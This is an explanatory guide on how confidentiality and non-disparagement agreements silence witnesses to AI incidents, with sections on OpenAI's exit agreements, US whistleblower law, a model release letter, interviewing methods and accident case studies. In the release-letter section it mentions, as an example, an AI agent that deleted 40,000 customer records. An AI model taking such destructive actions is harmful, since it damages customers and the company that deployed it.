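An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Hearings are usually closed, so the public may never learn that a company has taken action against a witness.

Penalties tied to shares can be larger than anything a court would award. AI companies pay staff partly in equity that vests, meaning employees earn it by staying for a set time. At a private company, they can often sell it only when the company arranges a sale. The investigator should therefore read the share plan as well as the severance agreement, looking for any power to cancel vested shares or exclude someone from a sale. Outside testers have no shares to lose, but a company can suspend the accounts they need for their work, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

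Many agreements also permit reports to government agencies, often through an exception near the end. An investigator who finds one should read it aloud to the witness, who may have forgotten it or never read it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI combined several of these terms in the agreements it gave to departing employees. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, the company had asked them since at least 2017 to promise never to criticise it. They also had to keep the agreement itself secret. Employees who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars. In at least two cases, employees had only seven days to sign, which left little time to find a lawyer.

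The secrecy term kept the other terms hidden from outsiders and from many people still working at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had spent two years there working on governance and forecasting, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. In May he wrote that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets estimated the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a chronology by a nonprofit that advises people inside AI companies. Kokotajlo said he wanted to remain able to criticise OpenAI, though he was not yet sure what he would say. He also noted that the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still bound him.

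The journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms in Vox on May 17, and OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Days later Gizmodo reported on leaked documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that gave the company power over former employees' equity. The signatures made his explanation harder to accept, though they do not prove that he had read the relevant passages.

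On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed. It also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones that weren't mutual, as NBC Los Angeles (2024) reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering most past employees.

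The releases were badly drafted, and their wording varied, as former employees found when they compared emails under the LessWrong post. One email released the recipient only from non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. Another said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", a statement of intention that might not bind the company later. One person pointed out that the original contract allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. Another person wanted to announce the release publicly, then realised that the promise to keep the agreement secret might still apply, and wrote to the company for permission. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, of whom only five had by then publicly reported being free.

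A former employee who had gone on to METR, which tests AI models, wrote that the financial penalties had never affected any decision. Keeping a reputation for honouring agreements had mattered more, so that AI companies would go on sharing confidential information. The former employee thought the ordinary confidentiality agreement did more to suppress criticism, since it covered anything an employee had seen inside the company. AI companies could also punish critics informally, for example by losing interest in joint research. OpenAI kept its confidentiality agreements in 2024, and in October 2026 it gave the handling of sensitive information as its reason for dismissing three safety researchers.

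On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, signed anonymously. The thirteen asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks and to stop threatening to take away critics' vested equity. They also wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and a culture in which staff could criticise openly. Finally, they asked companies not to retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that spring.

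In July, a complaint against OpenAI became public that anonymous whistleblowers had sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. In *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), their lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, listed four alleged violations. They alleged that OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the unlawful agreements confidential, and give up the rewards Congress created for whistleblowers. The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every such contract, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make it tell current and former staff their rights. In August, Grassley (2024), a US senator, asked Altman how many employees had asked permission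 to talk to federal authorities since 2023, and whether the company had agreed. The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint.

OpenAI changed its contracts because of bad publicity. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, observe that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another AI company could still propose the same terms. Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. A co-founder wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce them in older agreements. AIWI reports that in January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which scores AI companies on safety, gave only Anthropic full marks for stating that such agreements cannot stop safety whistleblowing. OpenAI and Google got seven out of ten. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers got zero because they had published no such protection.

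### What US law overrides

A contract term can be void or binding depending on whom the witness tells. These are the main US rules a witness to an AI incident might use.

| Rule | Who can use it | What it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, including contractors and customers | Telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law | Dangers that have nothing to do with investors |
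| Trade-secret immunity, 18 USC 1833(b) | Any individual | Giving a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected crime or other breach of law | The press, private researchers, and dangers that break no law |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees below the rank of supervisor | Discussing working conditions with colleagues, a union or the public | Managers, independent contractors and most trade secrets |
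| California's Silenced No More Act | Employees leaving a job in California | Discussing unlawful acts in the workplace | Conduct that is dangerous but lawful |

Rule 21F-17 is unusual because the SEC can penalise a company for the wording alone, without showing that it silenced anyone. The SEC first did this in 2015, to KBR. Before internal interviews, KBR's employees had to sign a statement warning that they could be dismissed for discussing the interview without permission. The SEC fined KBR $130,000, although it knew of nobody the company had stopped from coming forward. KBR rewrote the statement so that employees could report possible violations to any government agency without asking or telling the company.

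The penalties have since grown. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million, which GAO describes as the largest penalty the SEC had imposed for impeding a report. The firm had asked dissatisfied clients to sign a confidentiality agreement when it paid them more than $1,000, and at least 362 signed. The agreement allowed clients to answer the SEC's questions but not to contact the SEC first. By November 2024, the SEC had brought 32 cases over efforts to impede reports, including 11 in the fiscal year that had just ended.

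The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the SEC fined one of them, the energy company Monolith Resources, $225,000 for making departing employees waive whistleblower rewards. An AI incident falls under the rule only if it suggests a breach of securities law, for instance because the company had told investors that its safeguards worked. An engineer who knows that the safeguards failed, but not what the company told investors, may not realise that the rule could help her.

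The trade-secret immunity, which Congress passed in 2016, helps a witness who has to show an official how a model works. If an employee's confidentiality agreement leaves out notice of the immunity, the employer cannot recover punitive damages or lawyers' fees from that employee under the same statute. But the immunity covers only liability under trade-secret law, so a company may still try to sue for breach of contract. The immunity also does not excuse breaking into a system to get the information. In 2016 a federal court in Massachusetts refused to dismiss a case against an employee who had taken documents to his lawyer, because he had not yet proved that he qualified. A witness may therefore have to go through part of a lawsuit before the immunity helps.

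Labour law has become a less dependable protection for witnesses. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board held that McLaren Macomb, a Michigan hospital, had broken the law just by offering eleven workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. An appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing all the Board's reasoning. In February 2025 the Board's acting general counsel, who decides which cases to bring, withdrew guidance that had applied the decision widely. The withdrawal did not overturn the decision but made enforcement less likely, and the Board has since gained a new majority. A witness who wants to rely on the decision in 2026 should first ask a lawyer about the Board's latest rulings. The Board's main concern has always been labour relations rather than the public, so talking about exhausting shifts that led a team to miss alarms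 probably counts as discussing working conditions, while talking about a model's ability to help hackers probably does not.

Other protections depend on the agency or the state. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws, will not close a case if the settlement stops the employee from reporting to the government. The FTC declared in 2023 that contract terms that impede its investigations are unenforceable, but it has no power to protect witnesses from retaliation. At least sixteen states restrict secret settlements (Stanford Law School, 2026). California's SB 53 protects some reports about catastrophic AI risks, and Congress has been considering a broader AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

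None of these laws clearly protects a witness who tells a private investigator about conduct that was dangerous but legal, so such a witness needs the company's permission.

### How a clause becomes a gag order

Sarah Wynn-Williams was a public policy director at Facebook, now Meta, until the company dismissed her in 2017. Her severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause and required disputes to go to arbitration. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a memoir about her time there. Meta called it false and out of date, and asked an arbitrator for an emergency ruling.

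The day after publication, the arbitrator found that Meta would probably be able to show a breach of the agreement. He ordered Wynn-Williams to stop promoting the book, to make no further disparaging statements, and to do what she could to prevent further publication until a full hearing. He did not decide whether the book was true. That April, she testified at a Senate hearing about Meta's dealings with China. Senator Josh Hawley said at the hearing that Meta was threatening her with damages of $50,000 for each breach.

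Before the ruling, Wynn-Williams could speak and argue that her clause was too broad to enforce, at the risk of losing that argument. Afterwards she was under a direct order. A company can ask a court to confirm such an order, and disobeying it may then be contempt. She lost much of her ability to speak before anyone had heard the whole case. This speed matters to investigators because a company could get such an order between a witness's first and second interviews.

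The arbitrator had no such power over her publisher, which had signed nothing with Meta and went on selling the book. A researcher who has already recorded a witness's account may be in a similar position, though one who pressed the witness to break the contract is at greater legal risk. It is safer to get a release first. Without one, a witness with an arbitration clause should see a lawyer before the interview and report anything urgent to an agency she has a legally protected right to contact.

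### Data workers and their contractors

Data labellers and content moderators, who review disturbing or illegal material for online platforms, usually work for contractors, and many sign NDAs with little idea of which company's information they are protecting. Josh Dzieza interviewed labellers for a 2023 article in The Verge and found that their employers warned them not to discuss the work even with friends and colleagues. Code names hid the customer's identity, and each worker saw such a small part of a project that many did not know what they were training.

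These NDAs can limit what a plaintiff says even in a lawsuit. Selena Scola moderated content for Facebook through a staffing company and sued Facebook in 2018, saying that the work had given her post-traumatic stress disorder. Her lawyers left the details of what she had seen out of the complaint because of her NDA. Facebook agreed in 2020 to a $52 million settlement covering more than 10,000 moderators.

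Daniel Motaung did the same kind of work in Nairobi for Sama, a contractor that also labelled text for OpenAI. In 2022 he broke his NDA to describe the conditions to *Time* magazine and then sued Sama and Meta in Kenya. Meta's lawyers asked the judge to stop him and his legal team from discussing the case publicly. US rules would give a worker in Nairobi little help against a Kenyan employer, although Rule 21F-17 does not require a person who contacts the SEC to be American.

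The same problem could arise with automated vehicles. Sockin and colleagues cite a 2021 report that Uber required its ordinary drivers to sign NDAs if they wanted help after incidents such as carjackings. A remote operator working for a supplier could receive a similar offer after a crash, when she needs the money and before an investigator has contacted her.

An investigator should ask the AI developer for a list of its suppliers and their subcontractors, and then ask each of them for a release, because the developer cannot waive promises that a worker made only to a contractor. But the developer can require its contractors to waive those promises, and can put that requirement in its supply contracts before an incident occurs.

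### Do unenforceable terms still silence people?

For its March 2026 report, GAO interviewed officials at four federal agencies and people from six organisations with experience of advising whistleblowers or employers. Specialists told GAO that broad NDAs deter employees even when no court would enforce them, because employees do not know the NDAs are unenforceable and may have to pay a lawyer to find out. FTC officials had met people who refused to cooperate, or held something back, because of an NDA. GAO chose the agencies and organisations for their relevant experience, so the interviews show that this happens but not how often.

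In a related study, Sockin and colleagues tested whether NDAs suppress workers' bad reviews of their employers. California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, prohibited employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, though New Jersey's law covered only discrimination, harassment and retaliation. The researchers examined reviews posted on Glassdoor between January 2015 and June 2021. If NDAs had been suppressing bad reviews, ratings should have fallen after the laws took effect, and fallen most where NDAs had been most common.

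The researchers used the pay-comparison data, which covered 33,000 workers in 2017, to find out how common NDAs were. The proportion of workers with NDAs ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional and technical services. They then compared ratings before and after each law, in industries with more and fewer NDAs, and in states with and without a new law. The three states had also passed other measures against harassment, but those would affect every industry in a state, so comparing industries within the state removes most of their influence.

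The main analysis used about 3.65 million reviews, with an average rating of 3.48 stars out of five. Once a law took effect, ratings fell by an estimated 0.27 stars more in an industry where every worker had an NDA than in one where none did. For an industry where 60% of workers had one, that implies a drop of 0.16 stars (0.27 × 0.6), or about 4.7%. One-star reviews became 16% more common and five-star reviews 14.5% less common. Workers wrote about 8% more on the disadvantages of their jobs and no more on the advantages, and mentions of harassment and bullying rose by 22%. Workers were also 20% less likely to conceal details such as their job title. Complaints to OSHA and to the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination also increased.

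PNAS published a later version with similar figures in 2026. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) reports that ratings fell by about 6%, with the drop concentrated among employers that already had low ratings, and that mentions of harassment rose by 24%.

However, as Sockin and colleagues acknowledge, the laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, which could account for some of the new frankness. The researchers attributed 20–30% of the effect to news coverage of NDAs around the time the laws passed. Posting an anonymous review is also much less risky than describing an accident to an investigator under one's own name. And because legislators had restricted the terms and the press had publicised the change, the study is stronger evidence that NDAs in general keep people quiet than that unenforceable NDAs do. GAO's interviews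 are still the best evidence for the claim about unenforceable NDAs.

Two unpublished papers studied what happened after states weakened NDAs about misconduct. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) found that the press ran more articles about companies, and more negative ones. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early draft, reports that workplace safety improved and employers filled vacancies faster. If the safety finding holds up, some employers fixed problems once their staff could talk about them, which accident investigators also hope for.

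### Why employers use NDAs

If an engineer took a training method to a competitor, a company without an NDA would have to rely on trade-secret law. It would have to prove that the method was secret and that it had taken reasonable care to protect it. An NDA helps the company prove that it took such care, and lets the engineer know in advance what she may not share. Bullock and Arnold, who favour protection for whistleblowers, warn that too broad a law could let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to a rival. Safety is another reason to keep some AI methods confidential. One commenter on the LessWrong post supported contracts that forbid spreading ways to make models more capable, but opposed contracts that forbid criticism.

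A company may have to protect customers' privacy, partners' secrets and details of unfixed security flaws. When it settles a dispute, it may pay partly for confidentiality. Some employees want confidentiality too. For example, someone who has settled a harassment claim may not want their next employer to hear about it.

Restricting NDAs can have unwelcome effects. Chen and Ma studied venture-backed startups from 2014 to 2022 and found that NDA reforms reduced the hiring of women by about 8%, especially junior women. They attribute this to founders seeing a greater legal risk in employing people who might have a harassment claim. They also found that the affected firms promoted more women. These reforms concerned workplace misconduct, so a law that freed witnesses to discuss a failed AI agent might not have the same result.

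These are good reasons for an NDA that lists particular secrets, but poor reasons for a promise never to criticise a company, or for hiding that the promise exists. A company can already sue for defamation if a former employee lies about it.

### One clause, phrase by phrase

Suppose a former red-teamer signed OpenAI's old exit agreement and never received a release. She wants to tell an outside investigator that her team had two days to test a model and found a weakness it had no time to pursue. The agreement's non-disparagement sentence, reproduced in the LessWrong post, would affect her as follows.

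| Phrase | What it means for her |
|---|---|
| "refrain from communicating" | This covers a private conversation as well as an article. The sentence has no end date, so the promise could last for life. |
| "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" | Defamation and libel require a false statement. "Disparaging" and "derogatory" do not, so her account could qualify even if every word is true. |
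| "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation" | This is her best defence. She is describing a test in order to explain a failure. The company could reply that she knew the investigator would publish. |
| "to any third party" | An investigator is a third party, and so is a regulator. The sentence makes no exception for either. The law supplies one for some regulators. |
| "regarding OpenAI or any of the other Releasees" | Releasees are those whom she agreed not to sue. The term usually includes executives, investors and related companies, so naming the manager who set the deadline may be a separate breach. |

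Under another term, she would owe "all damages OpenAI might incur" from a breach, with no upper limit. People who knew the agreement disagreed about how much it prohibited. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the LessWrong post's interpretation of a neighbouring sentence was too broad, and that the ban on interfering with OpenAI's relationships was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business contacts. Another former employee signed assuming that the agreement could not possibly cover true and reasonable statements, and lawyers later told them it was probably unenforceable.

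The red-teamer would probably win, but she would have to speak first and argue her case afterwards, possibly to a private arbitrator and at her own expense. A clause that barred only statements she knows to be false would protect the company from lies and still let her describe the test.

### A release that a witness can rely on

The software company whose agent deleted 40,000 customer records now has an outside investigator. The support contractor who noticed the strange message has left, and he signed an NDA with his staffing agency. The company could send him the letter below after a lawyer has adapted it. The company, the agency and the contractor all sign it, which avoids the doubt that surrounded OpenAI's emails.

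> **You are free to talk about the database incident.** An outside investigator, named below, is investigating why our AI agent deleted customer records. You may tell the investigator anything you know about this, including earlier failures, near misses, and warnings that you or others gave. This letter overrides every agreement you have signed with us or your staffing agency, including any NDA, non-disparagement clause, severance agreement or share plan. You may show the investigator those agreements, and you may show this letter to anyone. You may criticise us, our managers and our products. You may explain how the agent behaved, what instructions and permissions it had, what the alarms showed and how people responded, even if we consider the information a trade secret. The investigator has agreed that we may ask for technical secrets, but not criticism, to be left out of the published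 report. Please do not hand over model weights, passwords, encryption keys or customers' records. If any of these matter, tell the investigator what they are and where we keep them, and we will arrange secure access. You may describe the password flaw to the investigator over the encrypted line below, but please do not tell anyone else how to exploit it until we have fixed it or until June 1, whichever comes first. You do not need to ask us before you talk or tell us afterwards. None of our staff or lawyers will attend unless you invite them. We will pay for five hours with a lawyer of your choice and will not ask what you discussed. We will not sue you or begin arbitration over what you tell the investigator, unless you deliberately lie. Nor will we end your work, give you a bad reference, cancel your shares or keep you out of a share sale. Your staffing agency makes the same promises. If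 we withdraw this permission, everything you have already said stays protected. Nothing in this letter limits what you may tell a government agency, a court or your own lawyer, or anything else the law already allows you to say. This letter takes effect when you, your staffing agency and an officer of our company have signed it. Please keep a copy.

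## Interviewing the operator after an accident

Once a witness has a release, the interviewer has to decide how soon to talk to her, whether she should come alone, whose lawyer may attend, whether to record the conversation and what to promise about how her answers will be used. Investigators made different choices after an oil rig explosion, a mine disaster and a self-driving car crash, and psychologists have tested some of the options in experiments.

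### What happens to a memory

People forget fastest at first. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published experiments in which he memorised lists of meaningless syllables and measured how much less effort it took to learn them again. He saved about 34% of the effort after a day and 21% after a month. An operator will remember an accident far better than a syllable, but may forget details such as the order in which five alarms went off just as quickly.

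Ron Wooten ran West Virginia's mine safety office when the Upper Big Branch coal mine exploded on April 5, 2010, killing 29 miners. Investigators questioned him ten months later (transcript in West Virginia Office of Miners' Health, Safety and Training, *The interview of Ron Wooten*, 2011). He remembered thunder and lightning as he reached the mine, and people vomiting when officials told the families about 18 deaths. He could not remember what time that was, or whether the rescue teams had already pulled out of the mine.

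Witnesses also come to remember details they heard from each other. Fiona Gabbert, Amina Memon and Kevin Allan (2003) showed the two people in each pair versions of a video filmed from different angles, so each saw details that the other could not. Both believed they had watched the same video. Of those who then discussed it with their partner, 71% went on to report a detail they had only heard about.

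An interviewer's wording can have a similar effect. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students a film of a car crash. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, and asked others the same question with the word "hit" instead. A week later, 32% of the first group and 14% of the second remembered broken glass, though the film showed none.

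After an AI incident, a witness may pick up details from the team's chat channel or from the agent itself, which can produce a fluent explanation of its own conduct in seconds. A supervisor who reads that explanation may later remember its reasons as ones she understood at the time, which is another reason for her to write her own account first. Gabbert, Lorraine Hope and Ronald Fisher found in 2009 that witnesses who filled in a structured written account soon after an event remembered more of it a week later.

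### The cognitive interview

Fisher and Edward Geiselman developed the cognitive interview, a method of guided recall, in the 1980s. The interviewer puts the witness at ease and asks her to think back to where she was, what she could hear and how she felt. She then reports everything she remembers, including details that seem trivial, while the interviewer stays quiet. Later she may go through the events backwards or describe them from another position in the room.

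In 1999, Günter Köhnken and colleagues combined 55 comparisons of the cognitive interview with ordinary interviews. The cognitive interview increased correct details by 0.87 standard deviations, so a typical witness interviewed this way gave more correct details than about four in five people in ordinary interviews. Errors also rose, by 0.28 standard deviations. The proportion of details that were correct was similar, at 85% in cognitive interviews and 82% in ordinary ones. A 2010 review by Memon, Christian Meissner and Joanne Fraser found an increase of 1.20 standard deviations in correct details and 0.24 in errors.

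Most of these experiments used students who had watched a film or a staged event and risked nothing by talking. In one field test with real crime witnesses, Miami detectives obtained 47% more information after training in the method than before. The method helps people remember, but it doesn't give an operator who is afraid of the consequences a reason to admit what she remembers.

A recording preserves more than notes do. Michael Lamb and colleagues compared recordings of interviews with children in abuse cases with the interviewers' notes, which were meant to be verbatim. The notes left out 25% of the relevant details and 57% of what the interviewers themselves had said, so nobody could have checked them for leading questions. But the researchers who studied lawyers and data breaches found that recording also makes some people say less. The interviewer should ask to record and, if the operator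 refuses, have a second person take notes.

### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, an oil rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 of the 126 people aboard. Survivors then spent more than 24 hours on ships, according to KPBS (2010). Coast Guard officers boarded the supply boat that had picked many of them up, gathered them in the galley and handed out forms for describing what they had seen. Christopher Choy, a deckhand, remembered someone saying that nobody would leave the boat until everyone had filled one in. A Coast Guard spokesman told PBS NewsHour (2010) that the law required such statements and that investigators wanted them before the boat reached shore.

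The Coast Guard had good reason to question the survivors early, but it did so in a crowded galley, where they could hear one another's accounts.

The second form came from Transocean, which owned the rig. The company brought survivors to a hotel near the New Orleans airport and gave them a single page with two statements to initial. One began "I was not a witness to the incident", as quoted in Talking Points Memo's *Transocean To Workers After Rig Explosion*, and the other denied any injury. The workers had not yet seen their families. HeraldNet's *Rig workers asked to sign statements, lawyers say* (2010) reported that, according to the workers' lawyers, the company told them to sign or they could not go home. Transocean denied coercing anyone. Choy signed, and later said in NPR's *Blast Survivors Kept Isolated On Gulf For Hours* that the form should not count because he had been awake for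 almost 40 hours.

An experiment supports his objection. In 2016 Steven Frenda and colleagues asked 88 students to sign a false statement that they had pressed a forbidden key on a computer. Half of those who had stayed up all night signed at the first request, compared with 18% of those who had slept.

The form also didn't ask what crew members knew about the rig before the explosion. In July 2010 Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified at a public hearing that the general alarm had been "inhibited". Sensors could still detect gas or fire and report it to a control panel, but the alarm would not sound throughout the rig unless somebody set it off by hand. Williams said managers did not want false alarms waking people at three in the morning. Transocean replied that the setting followed accepted practice and prevented unnecessary general alarms. A crew member who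 had known about the alarm for a year but slept through the explosion could truthfully have initialled the first statement.

### Upper Big Branch

The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy. The federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) decided to question witnesses in private, saying this would protect them from intimidation by the company. It promised to release their statements once the investigation ended, unless a witness asked for confidentiality or release might harm a criminal case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press.

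The miners had no union, but after the explosion some of them chose the United Mine Workers to represent them. The union sued for public hearings, and Massey also wanted an open investigation. The West Virginia Record's *UBB investigation not for private litigants, U.S. attorney says* observed, "Neither trusts the federal safety agency." The U.S. Department of Labor's *Court rules in favor of MSHA in UMWA challenge to public hearings* (2010) announced that a judge had ruled on May 20, 2010, that federal law did not authorise the lawsuit. The court therefore never decided whether public hearings were the better method.

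In *Industrial Homicide* (2011), the United Mine Workers of America complained that MSHA kept the union and the victims' families out of interviews but let Massey's representatives sit in on some of them. The union asked whom the agency was protecting the miners from. It also pointed out that MSHA could issue subpoenas only for public hearings. MSHA had its own interest to protect because it had been responsible for inspecting the mine. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that an MSHA lawyer tried to stop a state-appointed team from asking about the agency's conduct, and then tried to keep his objections off the public record.

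Even so, investigators learned a great deal from the interviews. *Fatal Underground Mine Explosion*, MSHA's official report by Page, Watkins and colleagues, drew on interviews with 269 people. Miners said managers had told them that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk, and MSHA had gone about four years without a complaint from anyone working in the mine. Several witnesses said managers had pressed them not to write hazards in the official inspection books. Staff recorded some of the missing hazards in separate books that Massey kept for production and maintenance.

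Managers were harder to interview. When West Virginia tried to compel their testimony, 18 current and former executives and managers invoked the Fifth Amendment, the constitutional right not to incriminate oneself (Wang, 2011, *Despite mining disaster, report says coal giant Massey 'has not changed'*). The union's list of them included foremen as well as the chief executive, Don Blankenship. The trade magazine Coal Age, in its critique *The West Virginia Governor's Independent Report*, complained that the state-appointed team had treated their silence as a sign of guilt. The objection is fair, because an innocent manager's lawyer would probably also have advised silence.

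MSHA worked out the likely physical causes without them, but the union still wanted to know what two senior managers had done during the three hours they spent underground just after the explosion. One of the two, Chris Blanchard, testified under an immunity agreement in 2015, at the trial where a jury convicted Blankenship of conspiring to violate safety rules.

Private interviews were the right choice for the miners, who feared for their jobs, but MSHA should have kept Massey's representatives out of them. It could also have held public hearings at the same time and subpoenaed the managers to testify.

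### Whose lawyer sits beside the witness

Federal law lets workplace inspectors from OSHA question any employee privately, even if the employer objects, according to J. J. Keller's *Is a company required to let OSHA privately interview an employee* (2025). Managers are an exception in practice. The National Law Review's *No. 2 of 10 Things Every Employer Should Know About OSHA* (2024) advises employers that a company lawyer may attend managers' interviews and that what managers say can count as evidence against the company. Employees may also refuse the interview, end it at any time, decline to let OSHA record it, or refuse to sign a statement, according to the National Law Review's *No. 3 of 10 Things Every Employer Should Know About OSHA*.

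A company can weaken this privacy by offering the employee a free lawyer. Even an honest lawyer may have a conflict of interest. If the operator's best defence is that her manager told her to ignore an alarm, a lawyer who also represents the company cannot safely advise her to say so. The World Socialist Web Site (2010), a partisan outlet, claimed that coal companies' lawyers routinely "represented" miners in MSHA interviews and that miners who refused risked punishment. An Upjohn warning tells an employee that the company's lawyer does not represent her, but it does not provide her with a lawyer of her own.

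A company can avoid the conflict by paying for a lawyer of the witness's choice, as in the release letter. The interviewer should ask at the start who is paying any lawyer in the room and whether that lawyer has other clients in the case. An interviewer who is a lawyer, or works for one, should also check the American Bar Association's model rules, under which a lawyer needs the consent of a company's lawyers before questioning a current employee whose own conduct might make the company liable. An operator often fits that description. Lawyers generally don't need this consent to question former employees.

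OSHA has no role in most AI incidents, because they don't injure anyone at work. An outside investigator would need the company's agreement to get the same privacy.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, Rafaela Vasquez was alone at the wheel of a Volvo that Uber had converted to drive itself. She was on the second lap of a test route in Tempe, Arizona, that she had completed 73 times. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next using the car's data and video from a camera facing Vasquez.

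| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg. The system classes her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path. |
| 5.2 | The laser sensor detects an unknown object, and the system assumes that it is standing still. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle and unknown object. The system predicts either no movement or travel along the next lane. |
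| 2.6 | The system classes her as a bicycle, at first a stationary one. |
| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane. The system plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle directly in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and the system holds back hard braking for one second. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up. |
| 0.2 | The one-second delay ends. An alert sounds and the system begins to plan a gradual slowdown. |
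| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel. The car is travelling at 39 mph. |

When the alert sounded, the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg. She died at the scene.

Each time the system reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Vasquez and other operators told the NTSB that they regularly saw people do this, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for it. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The operators could have pointed out the gap in the software if someone had asked them what they kept seeing.

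Uber had introduced the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake hard unnecessarily. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not if it could only make one less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

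Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made note-taking easier and that the change allowed it to run more cars. Vasquez, the operator, had started her training as the second person. According to techyes (2019), apparently an unofficial copy of a news article, she told investigators that the change coincided with the arrival of a new chief executive and "seemed to be more a policy decision". Fortune (2019) reported that Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, used two people in each car.

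Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, dismissed nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed video of Vasquez before the crash.

At least one manager, Robbie Miller, had warned Uber. On March 13, five days before the crash, he emailed executives and lawyers that the company's test cars were being damaged nearly every other day and that some operators had not been properly vetted or trained. He recommended two people in each car and a much smaller fleet. The Information published the email that December. The NTSB report lists 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode over about 18 months, and in most of them another vehicle hit Uber's car. Miller's higher rate may have included minor damage, or damage while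 people were driving, but an investigator would have needed to ask him.

### What Vasquez said, and what it cost her

Vasquez told the NTSB that her own phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it. The Tempe police obtained records from a video service showing that a television programme had streamed to her account from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covered the whole trip. She had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her lawyers later argued that she had only been listening to the programme and had been reading work messages on the company phone. The case never went to trial, so no court decided between these accounts.

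The operator's interview was a good source on why she was alone in the car and how often people crossed the road in front of it, but a poor one on where she was looking, which the records covered better.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber's head of system safety sat in the NTSB group that examined the company's operations. Green, a human-factors consultant, objects in the critique *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB put the operator first among the causes even though it accepted that people inevitably lose vigilance on such a task. The objection is reasonable, because the NTSB itself wrote that humans are "very poor" at watching automation for failures. But the NTSB also based its finding on probable cause on evidence that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

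Within two weeks of the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter on undisclosed terms, so their lawyers would not question Uber's staff under oath. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor, Sheila Polk, found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

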